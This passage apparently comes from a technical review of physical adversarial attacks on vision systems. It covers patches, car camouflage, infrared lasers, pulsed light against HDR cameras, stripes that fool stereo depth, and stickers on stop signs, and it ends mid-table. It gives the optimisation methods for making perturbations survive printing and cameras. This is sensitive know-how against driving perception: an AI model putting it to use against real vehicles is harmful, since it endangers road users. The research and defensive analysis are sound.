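Printing and projection also limit which perturbations an attacker can produce. A printer can't reproduce every colour that a pixel can hold. A projector can add light to a sign but can't remove any, so at a fixed exposure it can produce only the positive entries of δ. A digital perturbation usually has negative entries too.

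A digital attack may overstate what a printed version would achieve, even when it targets the right model. *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied models that estimate distance from two cameras. Earlier work had misled such models by covering digital images with repeated copies of an optimised texture. The same kind of texture performed poorly as a physical patch, and Xing's group had to redesign it with regular gaps between the copies.

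### Patches, painted cars and road drawings

The best-known patch comes from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown and colleagues at Google. Instead of perturbing one image, Brown's group looked for a single patch that would make a classifier give a chosen answer in any scene:

maximise over p: E [ log Pr(target class | A(p, x, t, l)) ]

The average E covers many background images and many positions, sizes and angles of the patch, so the result doesn't depend on one photograph. In their demonstration, the VGG16 classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed patch beside the banana, without altering or covering it, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

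Brown's group attributes the effect to the patch being extremely salient to the network, more so than real objects. This explanation relies on the classifier having to choose one label for the whole picture. A detector can report a toaster and a banana side by side, so a patch that determines a classifier's label does not necessarily hide anything from a detector.

Patches are also weak against cars with several cameras. Many driving systems combine the views from all their cameras into one bird's-eye map of the surroundings and detect vehicles on that map. A patch on one door disappears from view as soon as the patched car turns. Lyu's group tested an existing patch attack on such a system, BEVFormer, in a driving simulator. BEVFormer's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the system misses cars or reports false ones, was 0.618 for a normally painted car and 0.601 for one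 with the patches.

Lyu and colleagues instead covered the whole car with a pattern. They made a copy of each simulated scene without the car and had the model compute its internal map for both versions. They then adjusted the pattern to make the two maps as alike as possible around the car's position, so that the model's internal description would resemble that of an empty road. Average precision fell to 0.191 when they restricted the comparison to that position, but stayed at 0.612 when they didn't, since the car occupied only about 3% of the map. Scores also fell for four related versions of the model that were not used to develop the pattern, from between 0.51 and 0.75 to between 0.29 and 0.38.

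The group then printed the pattern, stuck it on a full-size Audi and photographed the car with six cameras in 150 positions. They counted a success when a model missed the car but had detected it in normal paint. The success rate was 49.6% for the model they had designed the pattern against and averaged 51.18% for three others, which is high for models the attacker had no access to. One of those three missed the car in 64% of cases, while the other two still found it about half of the time or more.

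It is also unclear how much of the physical effect comes from the optimisation. A camouflage designed for single-camera detectors barely affected BEVFormer in the simulator, lowering its score to 0.567, yet it had a 30% success rate on the real Audi. The group didn't photograph the car in an ordinary bold pattern to see how often the models miss any strangely decorated car. They acknowledge that lighting and the stretching of the print over the bodywork make reality differ from the simulation, and that each car shape needs its own pattern. Further training on 500 simulated images of the camouflaged car brought the score back up to 0.615, but they didn't report designing a new pattern against the retrained model.

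Attacks painted on the road depend even more on the viewpoint. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) proposes an appearing attack based on anamorphic art, the technique street artists use to make a flat drawing look solid from one spot. From anywhere else, the drawing looks distorted. In simulation, detectors identified it as a real object in over 90% of frames under the best conditions and 60–80% in worse ones, but only once the car was within six to ten metres. Shuvo and Hossain restricted the colours to those a printer can produce, but didn't test the drawing on a real road. The attack doesn't fit the usual definition of an adversarial example very well, because a person at the same spot might see a solid object too.

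### Light that only the camera records

An attacker can also change the light instead of the objects. Projectors can throw an image onto a sign or a road, but Shuvo and Hossain describe earlier projector attacks as limited to night-time. Infrared light has the advantage of being invisible to people but detectable by many camera sensors.

*Invisible Reflections* (2024) tested infrared lasers aimed at traffic signs, using two types of sign-recognition system and four infrared-sensitive cameras. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases indoors with everything stationary, and in at least 80.5% outdoors from a moving vehicle. It didn't require access to the recognition model's weights.

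A small pixel budget limits how much the pixels change and, with that, how much a person notices. An infrared laser can change the recorded pixels a lot while a passer-by sees an ordinary sign, because the camera records infrared light that the human eye can't see. A large pixel change can therefore be less noticeable in the street than a small one on a screen.

The researchers also tried a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It certified a wrong answer as safe in at least 33.5% of cases. The guarantee covers only the kind of change its designers assumed, and a patch of reflected light may not be that kind. A detector based on the physical properties of laser reflections did better, catching 96% of the attacks.

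The viewing angle seems to matter less than one might expect. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) moved a camera sideways in half-metre steps to imitate different lane positions, and measured an average success rate above 90% at almost all of them. Success dropped at some positions where the infrared source reflected strongly off the sign. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) replaces the fixed source with a rapidly rotating infrared display that draws a pattern in the camera's image, which an attacker can switch on for one approaching car. Unlike a sticker, the display leaves nothing on the sign for an inspector to find afterwards.

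All of these attacks need a camera that records infrared. A filter in front of the sensor would block much of that light, but some driver-assistance systems use infrared to see better at night.

### Flashes between exposures

The next attack works inside the camera, before the image reaches a recognition model. A single exposure can't capture both a dark road and bright headlights well, so many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). Merging relies on the light staying the same across the exposures.

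Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, break this assumption with a pulsed light pointed at the camera. If Xᵢ is what exposure i would normally record, Qᵢ is the extra light that falls within it, and H is the merging software, then

image = H(X₁ + Q₁, X₂ + Q₂, …, Xₙ + Qₙ)

In one sensor design that the group cites, the shortest exposure lasts about 0.8 milliseconds and the longest about 50, so a short pulse of light is much more likely to fall within the longest exposure than the shortest. H then combines exposures that give conflicting measurements of the scene's brightness, and the result depends on the manufacturer's software, which is usually secret.

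The group tested seven cameras in a dimly lit room, with the light two metres away. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50.0% of the frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same measured brightness, compared with 33.7% on a Wyze home security camera. Two other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures, and one lost contrast only in parts of the image.

Comparing the pulses with a steady light exaggerates the darkening, because a steady light brightens a dim room. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 without any light, 68.2 under the steady light and 9.0 under the pulses, so the pulses left the typical frame only slightly darker than the unlit room. The steady light is still a useful control because it shows that the timing of the pulses matters, not just their brightness. In all ten trials, the pulses also made the Wyze camera turn on its own spotlight or infrared lamp,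 as it does in the dark. Neither a steady light nor random flashes ever did.

Merging exposures can't explain all of the darkening, though. In a camera that took single exposures, 27.0% of frames also darkened by at least half compared with the steady light, although only 1.0% darkened by 80%.

For a test closer to driving, Domeke's group used a comma 3X, a camera device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car stayed parked, with the light three metres in front of the camera. The image area showing a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23.0% of the frames, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%, but in the median frame the cone was more than three times as bright as before. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian only became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's screen stopped showing a planned or blocked path, but the group says the test doesn't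 establish that the system failed to detect objects or control the car.

Range and daylight are the main obstacles. In the group's simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres, which a car at 40 km/h covers in 0.9 seconds. At night, with the light four metres away, a 2-watt source reduced brightness by 15% and a 20-watt source reduced it by 80%. In daylight, the change stayed below about 8% even at the closest distance.

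The group's proposed defence checks the exposures before the camera merges them and discards one that is inconsistent with the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes in which only the longest of three exposures was corrupted, it found the bad exposure every time. The typical error in brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. The group didn't test it on sequences with several corrupted exposures or inside a commercial camera.

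### Stripes that change a distance

Some vehicles, drones and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one at almost the same position. The difference in position, measured in pixels, is the disparity, d. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the formula for the distance:

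Z = f · B / d

f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. To find d, a simple program takes a small window from the left picture and slides it along the same row of the right picture. At each shift it adds up the squared differences between the pixel values, then takes the shift with the smallest total as d.

This works well if each part of the scene looks different from its neighbours. Regular stripes make several positions look alike, as textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describe. A made-up example shows how the wrong position can even look better than the right one. Suppose f is 1,050 pixels and B is 0.12 metres, so f · B = 126. A striped board 12 metres away then has a disparity of 10.5 pixels, and its stripes repeat every 4.5 pixels.

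| Shift | Match between the stripes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | exact, one repeat too few | 21 m |
| 10 or 11 pixels | half a pixel off | 12.6 or 11.5 m |
| 15 pixels | exact, one repeat too many | 8.4 m |

The program compares only whole-pixel shifts, so it can't test the true value of 10.5. The two wrong shifts line the stripes up perfectly, and the program places the board either nine metres too far away or 3.6 metres too close. The error is larger when the shift is too small than when it is too large by the same number of pixels, because the distance formula divides by the shift, d.

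Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that a weakness of this kind affects real equipment. They traced it to the way stereo cameras sample the scene into pixels and to calibration, which aligns the two images. Using simple repeating patterns, with no machine learning, gradients or optimised textures, they could control the distance that a system assigned to a real obstacle. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer.

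The group tested two widely used classical matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance) and a second commercial camera, the Intel RealSense D435. The deep-learning models had a vulnerability similar to that of the classical algorithms, although they compute distance differently. The group also found existing defences ineffective. These results make it unlikely that the problem comes from one manufacturer's mistake.

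The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the vehicle behind it judged part of the car to be closer than it was. The pattern can be small, and half a second of it was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. Simulations reproduced the attack at speeds of up to 40 km/h. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that a fence with regular stripes can cause the same error by accident.

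Lights and images without stripes can also mislead depth estimates. In *DoubleStar* (2021), two light sources produced a bright spot in each lens's picture. The matching program treated the spots as one object and reported an obstacle that wasn't there. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes with illusions, such as flat artwork that looks solid, and found that the scenes fooled leading depth models that use one camera, two cameras or several.

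Xing's group reported poor physical results for repeated textures, which came from an optimisation against digital images. Plain stripes instead exploit the matching step that all stereo systems need. They worked better in the real world, perhaps because they depend less on exact pixel values.

Robust accuracy for an image classifier doesn't measure this failure. Both pictures from a stereo camera show a car with stripes on it, and a classifier could label each one "car" with full confidence. The error is in the distance, which comes from comparing the two pictures, so a classifier test would miss it at any value of ε. The test doesn't cover the pulsed-light attack either. The damage to a darkened frame can be written as a δ, but PGD starts from a finished image and can't show whether a flashing light would make a particular camera produce that frame. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*,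 sort 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception into 20 methods, some of which target LiDAR or radar and involve no camera image.

The remedy for the stripes is also outside the classifier, since adversarial training of the classifier would not change the matching step. Bhupathiraju's group changed the classical algorithms to detect when several positions match about equally well and avoid choosing a wrong distance. They also modified the deep-learning models to respond differently to repeating patterns.

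## How a perturbation is made to survive printing, distance and the camera

PGD produces a perturbation as numbers in a file. To use it on a road sign, an attacker has to print it, and a camera has to turn it back into numbers. Printing, distance and the camera each change the pattern, and a perturbation of 8/255 is so small that these changes can easily erase it.

### What happens to a change of 8/255

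Coarse patterns survive averaging better than fine ones. Two patterns on a printed sign show this, at a distance where each pixel of the pattern fills one pixel of the camera. In the fine pattern, every value moves up or down at random by eight brightness steps. In the coarse pattern, large blocks of pixels move up or down together. When a stage averages n neighbouring pixels, the fine pattern partly cancels, like the checkerboard in the previous section, and its typical size falls from 8 to 8/√n. The coarse pattern keeps its full size inside a large block because the pixels there all move the same way. The table gives one example for each stage.

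| Stage | Example | Fine pattern | Coarse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer colours | print has 70% of the intended contrast | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Lighting | half as much light, same exposure | 4 | 4 |
| Distance | camera three times as far away | 2.7 | 8 |
| Angle | sign turned by 60°, so it looks half as wide | 5.7 | 8 |
| Lens | image lands half a pixel to one side | 5.7 | 8 |
| Blur | each pixel mixes equally with its eight neighbours | 2.7 | 8 |
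| Resizing | picture shrinks from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide | 2.7 | 8 |

The losses from distance and resizing add up. If the camera is three times as far away and the software then shrinks the picture to a third of its width and height, 81 pixels of the fine pattern end up in one. Less than one brightness step of the pattern is then left, and rounding to whole steps can remove it.

A printer can also erase a difference completely. If two reds in the file are both stronger than the ink can produce, they print as the same red. Glare also erases differences, because every value above 255 becomes 255. An error that affects the whole print equally does less harm. If every red comes out 20 steps too dark, a raised pixel and a lowered neighbour still differ by 16.

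Most camera sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and software in the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. The software also smooths out random noise, which a faint, fine pattern closely resembles.

JPEG compression removes much more of the fine pattern than of the coarse one. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 waves, and rounds the strength of each wave. The fine pattern adds about 8 to the strength of every wave. At a medium quality setting, the strengths of the finest waves are rounded to multiples of about 100, so most of this disappears. A coarse pattern that raises the whole block by 8 adds 64 to the strength of the slowest wave, where the rounding step is only 16.

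Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measured the combined effect of printing and photographing on six ImageNet images, using an office laser printer and an iPhone. The classifier got five of the six unperturbed images right, both from the files and from photographs of the printed pages. After PGD with a budget of 8/255, it got none right from the files but still got three right from photographs of the printed pages.

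The group then used BPDA, the technique that had broken defences that lacked useful gradients. At each of the twelve steps, they printed the current version of each image, photographed it and computed the loss on the photograph, then calculated the gradient as if the printer and camera had changed nothing. The classifier now got none of the six printed images right at 8/255 or 4/255, and two right at 2/255. A faint pattern can therefore survive printing if the attacker adapts it to the printer and camera. But the group tested only six images, used markers on the page that let software straighten and crop each photograph, and did not test the patterns at other distances.

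### Kurakin's photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first test of this kind in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed ordinary and attacked ImageNet photographs, photographed the pages with a phone, and cropped the pictures automatically using QR codes in the corners. The attacks made no allowance for the printer or the camera. The pictures were taken in normal indoor light with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page, and each test used 102 randomly chosen images.

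"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared FGSM, the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start) and an iterative attack aimed at the class the network considered least likely. Its main measure was the destruction rate, which is the share of images classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it that the network classified correctly again once they were printed and photographed.

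| Attack | Budget | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photos of them | Accuracy on photos of unaltered images | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 30.4% | 49.0% | 70.6% | 33.3% |
| Basic iterative | 8/255 | 26.5% | 51.0% | 72.5% | 52.1% |
| Least likely class | 8/255 | 0.0% | 69.6% | 76.5% | 86.3% |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16/255 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
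| Least likely class | 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-class attack was the most effective of the three on digital images but the least effective once they were printed. At 8/255, it left no digital image correctly classified, but after printing it lowered the network's accuracy by only seven points compared with unaltered photographs. FGSM, the crudest attack, survived printing best. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler perturbations, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

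A further test supports this, using only images on which the attack had already produced a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence. For the basic iterative method at 8/255, the destruction rate rose to 64.7% despite the high confidence. High confidence on the digital file seems to come partly from exact pixel values that a photograph doesn't reproduce.

To find out which stages undo the attack, they also applied single changes digitally to 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% of the examples from iterative attacks.

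### Lu's stop signs

Kurakin's phone photographed each page from about one position, whereas a car's camera photographs a sign from a different distance in every frame. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested whether the attacks survive these changes in distance. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of them, and perturbed each in three ways to make the YOLO detector miss it. They deliberately chose a very large perturbation budget of 51/255. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to about two and five metres from a full-size, 30-inch sign.

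| Version of the sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative FGSM | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS (the 2013 method of Szegedy's group) | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate from close up, but none had any effect from farther away. The group also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the perturbed signs. In one run, it classified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. The viewing angle also mattered. In the laboratory, with the camera about 20 centimetres away, the detector consistently classified one perturbed sign as a toilet from one angle.

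Lu and colleagues argued that a car could take a majority vote over many frames and concluded that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances".

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres, the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so the attacks had few detections left to prevent. The group also admits that much of its attack targeted parts of the detector's output unrelated to the stop sign.

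One attack, however, was stronger from farther away. The group made a second, coarser set of perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier and also tested them on YOLO. The FGSM version lowered detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. This set had only 30 signs, but the result fits the arithmetic for coarse patterns.

Most importantly, Lu's group computed each perturbation for only a single view. They recognised this and asked whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions.

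### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered within months. Their method, expectation over transformation, is the one that researchers later turned against defences that make random choices. The attacker first chooses a set T of conditions that the picture may go through, such as rotations, changes of light and camera noise. Each condition is a function t that turns the attacker's pattern into what the classifier receives. The attacker then looks for one perturbation that works well on average:

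maximise over δ: E [ log Pr(target class | t(x + δ)) ], with t drawn at random from T

The average visible difference between t(x + δ) and t(x) must also stay small. Athalye's group measured it in a colour space where equal distances look about equally large to a person. They subtracted a penalty proportional to the difference from the attack's objective, instead of setting a fixed limit.

To use the idea in PGD with an ordinary ℓ∞ budget, the program draws n conditions at every step and averages their gradients:

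δ ← Π( δ + α · sign( (1/n) Σ ∇L(θ, tᵢ(x + δ), y) ) )

The program averages the gradients from n views, and the rest of the step stays the same. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is +2 in one view and −1, −2 and −0.5 in three others. The average is −0.375, so the program lowers the value, although raising it would help in the first view. The gradients for a fine pattern tend to change sign when the camera moves slightly, so they cancel in the average. The gradients for a coarse shape keep the same sign in most views, so the shape remains. Each step takes more computing time because it needs n gradients instead of one.

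For a solid object, t is a program that renders an image of it, as in Lyu's work on painted cars. Once the position and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the image is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface plus a constant, which makes the gradient simple to compute. Athalye's group averaged over 40 images per step and reused up to 32 of them in the next step to save time.

They tested the method on flat images, simulated objects and real ones, with randomly chosen target classes:

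| Test | Views | Classified as the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 simulated views of each | 96.4% |
| 200 patterns on ten simulated objects | 100 simulated views of each | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, but it recognised the altered turtle in only 2% of the photographs and the altered baseball in 10%. When it did not choose the target class, it often chose a similar one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

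The turtle shows that one pattern can fool a classifier from many angles and under very different lighting. It is weaker evidence against Lu's point about distance, because the group designed the pattern for camera distances of only 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, whereas the distances in Lu's photographs differed by a factor of three. The systems were also different, since the turtle fooled a classifier and Lu had tested a detector.

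A perturbation usually has to be stronger to work across a wider range of conditions, which is one reason physical attacks are usually easy to see. A pattern that has to withstand only rotations of up to 30 degrees can be fainter than one that also has to withstand shifts and changes of size. If the range is too wide, no pattern works.

### Why this is no longer a worst case

Ordinary PGD searches for the perturbation that most increases the classifier's loss on one fixed image. Expectation over transformation instead uses the average loss over sampled conditions. The perturbation it finds can therefore fail completely in some of those conditions.

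Suppose an attacker wants a sign misread at four distances and has two candidate patterns. Pattern A gives the target class a probability of 99% at three distances and 5% at the fourth. Pattern B gives it 45% at all four, with the rest spread thinly over many other classes, so the target still ranks first. The average logarithm of the target's probability is −0.76 for A and −0.80 for B. The method maximises this average, so it selects A, although only B fools the classifier at all four distances. An attacker who has to succeed throughout the approach would do better to maximise the target's probability at the distance where it is lowest.

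The success rate also depends on the conditions a tester samples. The turtle's 82% comes from one set of 100 photographs, and a set with more distant or darker views could give a different number. Athalye's group points out that the method is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range of conditions.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Averaging can also deal with printing errors. Athalye's group found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so they included random colour shifts among the conditions they averaged over. These shifts were as large as 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times 8/255, and the pattern had to work across that range.

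Another approach is to avoid colours that the printer can't produce. According to Xu's group, work from 2016 on patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition introduced penalties for unprintable colours and for rough patterns. The non-printability score compares each colour c in the pattern with the set P of colours the printer can produce:

NPS = Σ over c of ( Π over p in P of |c − p| )

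If c is in the set, one of the factors is zero, so the product is zero. For example, suppose the printer can produce only the grey values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A value of 0.5 adds nothing to the score, while 0.3 adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024. An attack that minimises this score along with its main objective moves towards printable colours.

The smoothness penalty, called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of a patch:

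TV = Σ ( |Pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Pᵢ,ⱼ| + |Pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Pᵢ,ⱼ| )

The absolute differences between neighbouring pixels add up to 3 in a row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, and to 1 in a row with the values 0, 0, 1, 1. Both rows contain as much black as white, but the second has a coarser pattern, which survives blur and distance better.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined several of these ideas in a method they called Robust Physical Perturbations. Its objective has three parts:

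minimise over δ: λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E [ L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), target class) ]

M is a mask, a grid of ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros elsewhere. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets its weight. The second term favours printable colours. The third is the average loss for the target label over many images xᵢ of the sign, where Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in each image.

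The images were real photographs, taken at different distances, angles and light levels, and versions that Eykholt's group had cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. The group argued that simulated changes alone, as in Athalye's method, may miss subtle physical effects.

To decide where to put the stickers, the group first let the perturbation cover the whole sign but penalised its ℓ1 norm, which favours a few strong changes over many weak ones. These changes showed where the classifier was most sensitive. The group then drew a mask over those areas, shaped to look like graffiti or abstract art, and searched again with an ℓ2 penalty.

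The main target, LISA-CNN, was a small network of four layers, three of them convolutional, that distinguished 17 American road signs and classified 91% of its test images correctly. The attack was meant to make it read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. For the road test, they filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame.

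| Attack on LISA-CNN | Read as the speed limit, laboratory | Read as the speed limit, driving |
|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers, abstract art | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering | 66.7% | not reported |

The network classified the unaltered stop sign correctly in every image. The 100% result for the abstract stickers is based on 15 images, and the margin was sometimes narrow. In one image, the network assigned a probability of 37% to the speed limit sign and 31% to the stop sign. On a second network, trained mostly on German signs, similar stickers produced the intended wrong label in 80% of the laboratory images and 87.5% of the driving frames.

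Both networks were classifiers, and in these tests a person had cropped every image to the sign by hand. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images partly at random, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on the second network. If any wrong label counts as a success, since any would be a safety problem, the stickers still succeeded 90% and 100% of the time. The group also had full access to both networks.

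### From cropped signs to video

A detector has to find a sign before it can classify it. Lu's group replied to Eykholt's stickers with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which showed that leading detectors of the time still recognised the altered signs, as *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts. By December 2017, however, Eykholt's group had extended its method to the YOLO detector, and Lu's group had itself published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017).

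In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested such attacks on video in much more varied conditions. Their target was YOLO v5, trained on Chinese road signs. They added blur and changes in resolution to Athalye's list of conditions, to imitate a shaking camera and a sign at different distances. They also pasted the sign at random sizes into many street scenes, so that the pattern wouldn't depend on one background.

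A further problem is that YOLO v5 considers 25,200 candidate boxes in a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with the sign. Lu's first attack had tried to change the detector's whole output. Jia's hiding attack instead keeps only boxes that overlap the sign well and takes the ten in which the detector is most confident that there is an object. For each of these, it minimises

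1 / (1 − P)

where P is that confidence. The value is 10 when P is 0.9 and about 1.1 when P is 0.1, so the search concentrates on the boxes most likely to give the sign away. A second term keeps the altered sign similar to the original.

The group tested four attacks. Three altered a 40 km/h sign, and the fourth, the appearing attack, made the detector report a 5 km/h sign in a pattern that is meaningless to people. The second column below comes from a drive at 20–30 km/h on a sunny day. The others come from separate tests on detectors the group had not used to design the patterns.

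| Attack | YOLO v5, driving | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the sign | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Any wrong label | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Read as 60 km/h | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Appearing | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the differences to what each attack has to achieve. Hiding a sign only requires removing the features a detector uses to recognise it, which are probably similar across detectors, but making it look like a particular other sign requires imitating features in a way that suits one detector and may not work on another.

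Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on conditions. At 25–30 metres, the attack that turned 40 into 60 worked in 3% of frames when the sign was 1.5 metres above the ground and in 57% when it was 5.5 metres above. At night, this attack almost always failed within ten metres. The appearing attack nearly always failed beyond 25 metres in daylight. Lu's observation that an attack works best over a limited range of distances therefore still held for some attacks, but the range had become much wider.

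Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, warn that research code is often too immature to reuse directly. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, nevertheless came close to the original results for two attacks. They got 98.7% with Jia's attack on the same kind of detector, compared with 98.8% in the original, and 60.5% with the detector version of Eykholt's method, compared with 63.5%. However, attacks of this kind mostly failed when the group tried them on commercial cars.

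### Attacks that carry across models

An attacker usually doesn't know which detector a car uses, but can average over several models as well as over viewing conditions. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight given to each detector during the search so that neither dominated. They then tested the patch on SSD, which they had not used in the design.

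The figures below are the detectors' average precision over all classes on a standard set of everyday photographs, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The plain grey patch is a control, because any patch hides part of the object. AdvPatch is an earlier method, used here only with YOLOv5.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
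| AdvPatch | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

The new patch lowered SSD's score by 25 points compared with the grey one, but the older patch already lowered it by 19. The adjustable weights contributed little, since SSD's score was 32.2% without them. The smoothness penalty mattered more for Faster R-CNN, whose score rose from 29.3% to 37.8% when Zhu and colleagues left it out, while SSD's hardly changed. This test didn't involve a printer, so smoothness seems to help with more than printing.

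Zhu's group also placed printed patches on real cars and people, and published photographs in which the detectors miss them. They gave no success rates for these trials, so the figures in the table apply only to patches pasted into image files.

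## Whether robustness within a pixel budget protects against stickers

The stickers and patches in the previous section mostly fooled models with ordinary training. Training with PGD makes a classifier much harder to fool with faint changes, so it might also help against stickers. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested this on traffic signs and faces in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. PGD training helped somewhat on signs, but on faces it sometimes made the classifier easier to fool.

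### Stop signs and spectacle frames

For the signs, Wu's group used LISA-CNN, the network Eykholt's group had attacked, and 40 pictures of stop signs. They pasted stickers into the image files in the positions Eykholt's group had used, then adjusted the stickers' colours for up to 1,000 steps with full access to each model. Any wrong label counted as a success.

The comparison covered a network with ordinary training, one trained against PGD with a budget that rose from 4/255 to 16/255, and one that used randomised smoothing, which classifies each picture by a vote over 1,000 noisy copies.

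| Defence | All signs, no attack | Stop signs, no attack | Stickers, 10 steps | Stickers, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 100% | 42.5% | 25.0% |
| PGD training | 97.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 70.0% | 62.5% |

Under the strongest attack, PGD training raised accuracy from 25% to 42.5%, a difference of seven signs out of 40. This was the best result from several training budgets, and most of the others barely improved on ordinary training. The same network did resist the kind of attack it was trained against, classifying 86.8% of all signs correctly under PGD at 8/255, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary network. Wu's group concluded that the norm ball is a poor model of a sticker.

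Smoothing did better than PGD training on stop signs but failed on faces. In the face test, the classifier had to name one of ten people, and the attack coloured in a pair of spectacle frames that covered 6.5% of the picture. With smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks, and often near zero under strong ones. The most resistant PGD-trained network scored under 40% against strong attacks. It also scored below 70% with no attack, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary network.

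Wu's group also tried a square patch at random positions and angles. When it covered 5% of a face picture, the PGD-trained network got 48.3% right and the ordinary network got 80.7%. On signs, the PGD-trained network did better, getting 86.9% right compared with 75.9%.

### Why the protection may not carry over

A linear classifier shows how a model can pass a PGD test and still fail against a sticker. Suppose it classifies a 32 × 32 picture correctly whenever its score is positive, and the score is 1 without an attack. The absolute values of its 3,072 weights add up to 20. PGD with a budget of 8/255 can lower the score by at most 0.031 × 20 = 0.63, so the answer stays correct however the weights are distributed over the picture.

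A 7 × 7 pixel sticker covers 147 of the image's values, three per pixel. If it can change each by 0.5, it can lower the score by half the total weight on those values.

| | Weights spread evenly | Half the weight under the sticker |
|---|---|---|
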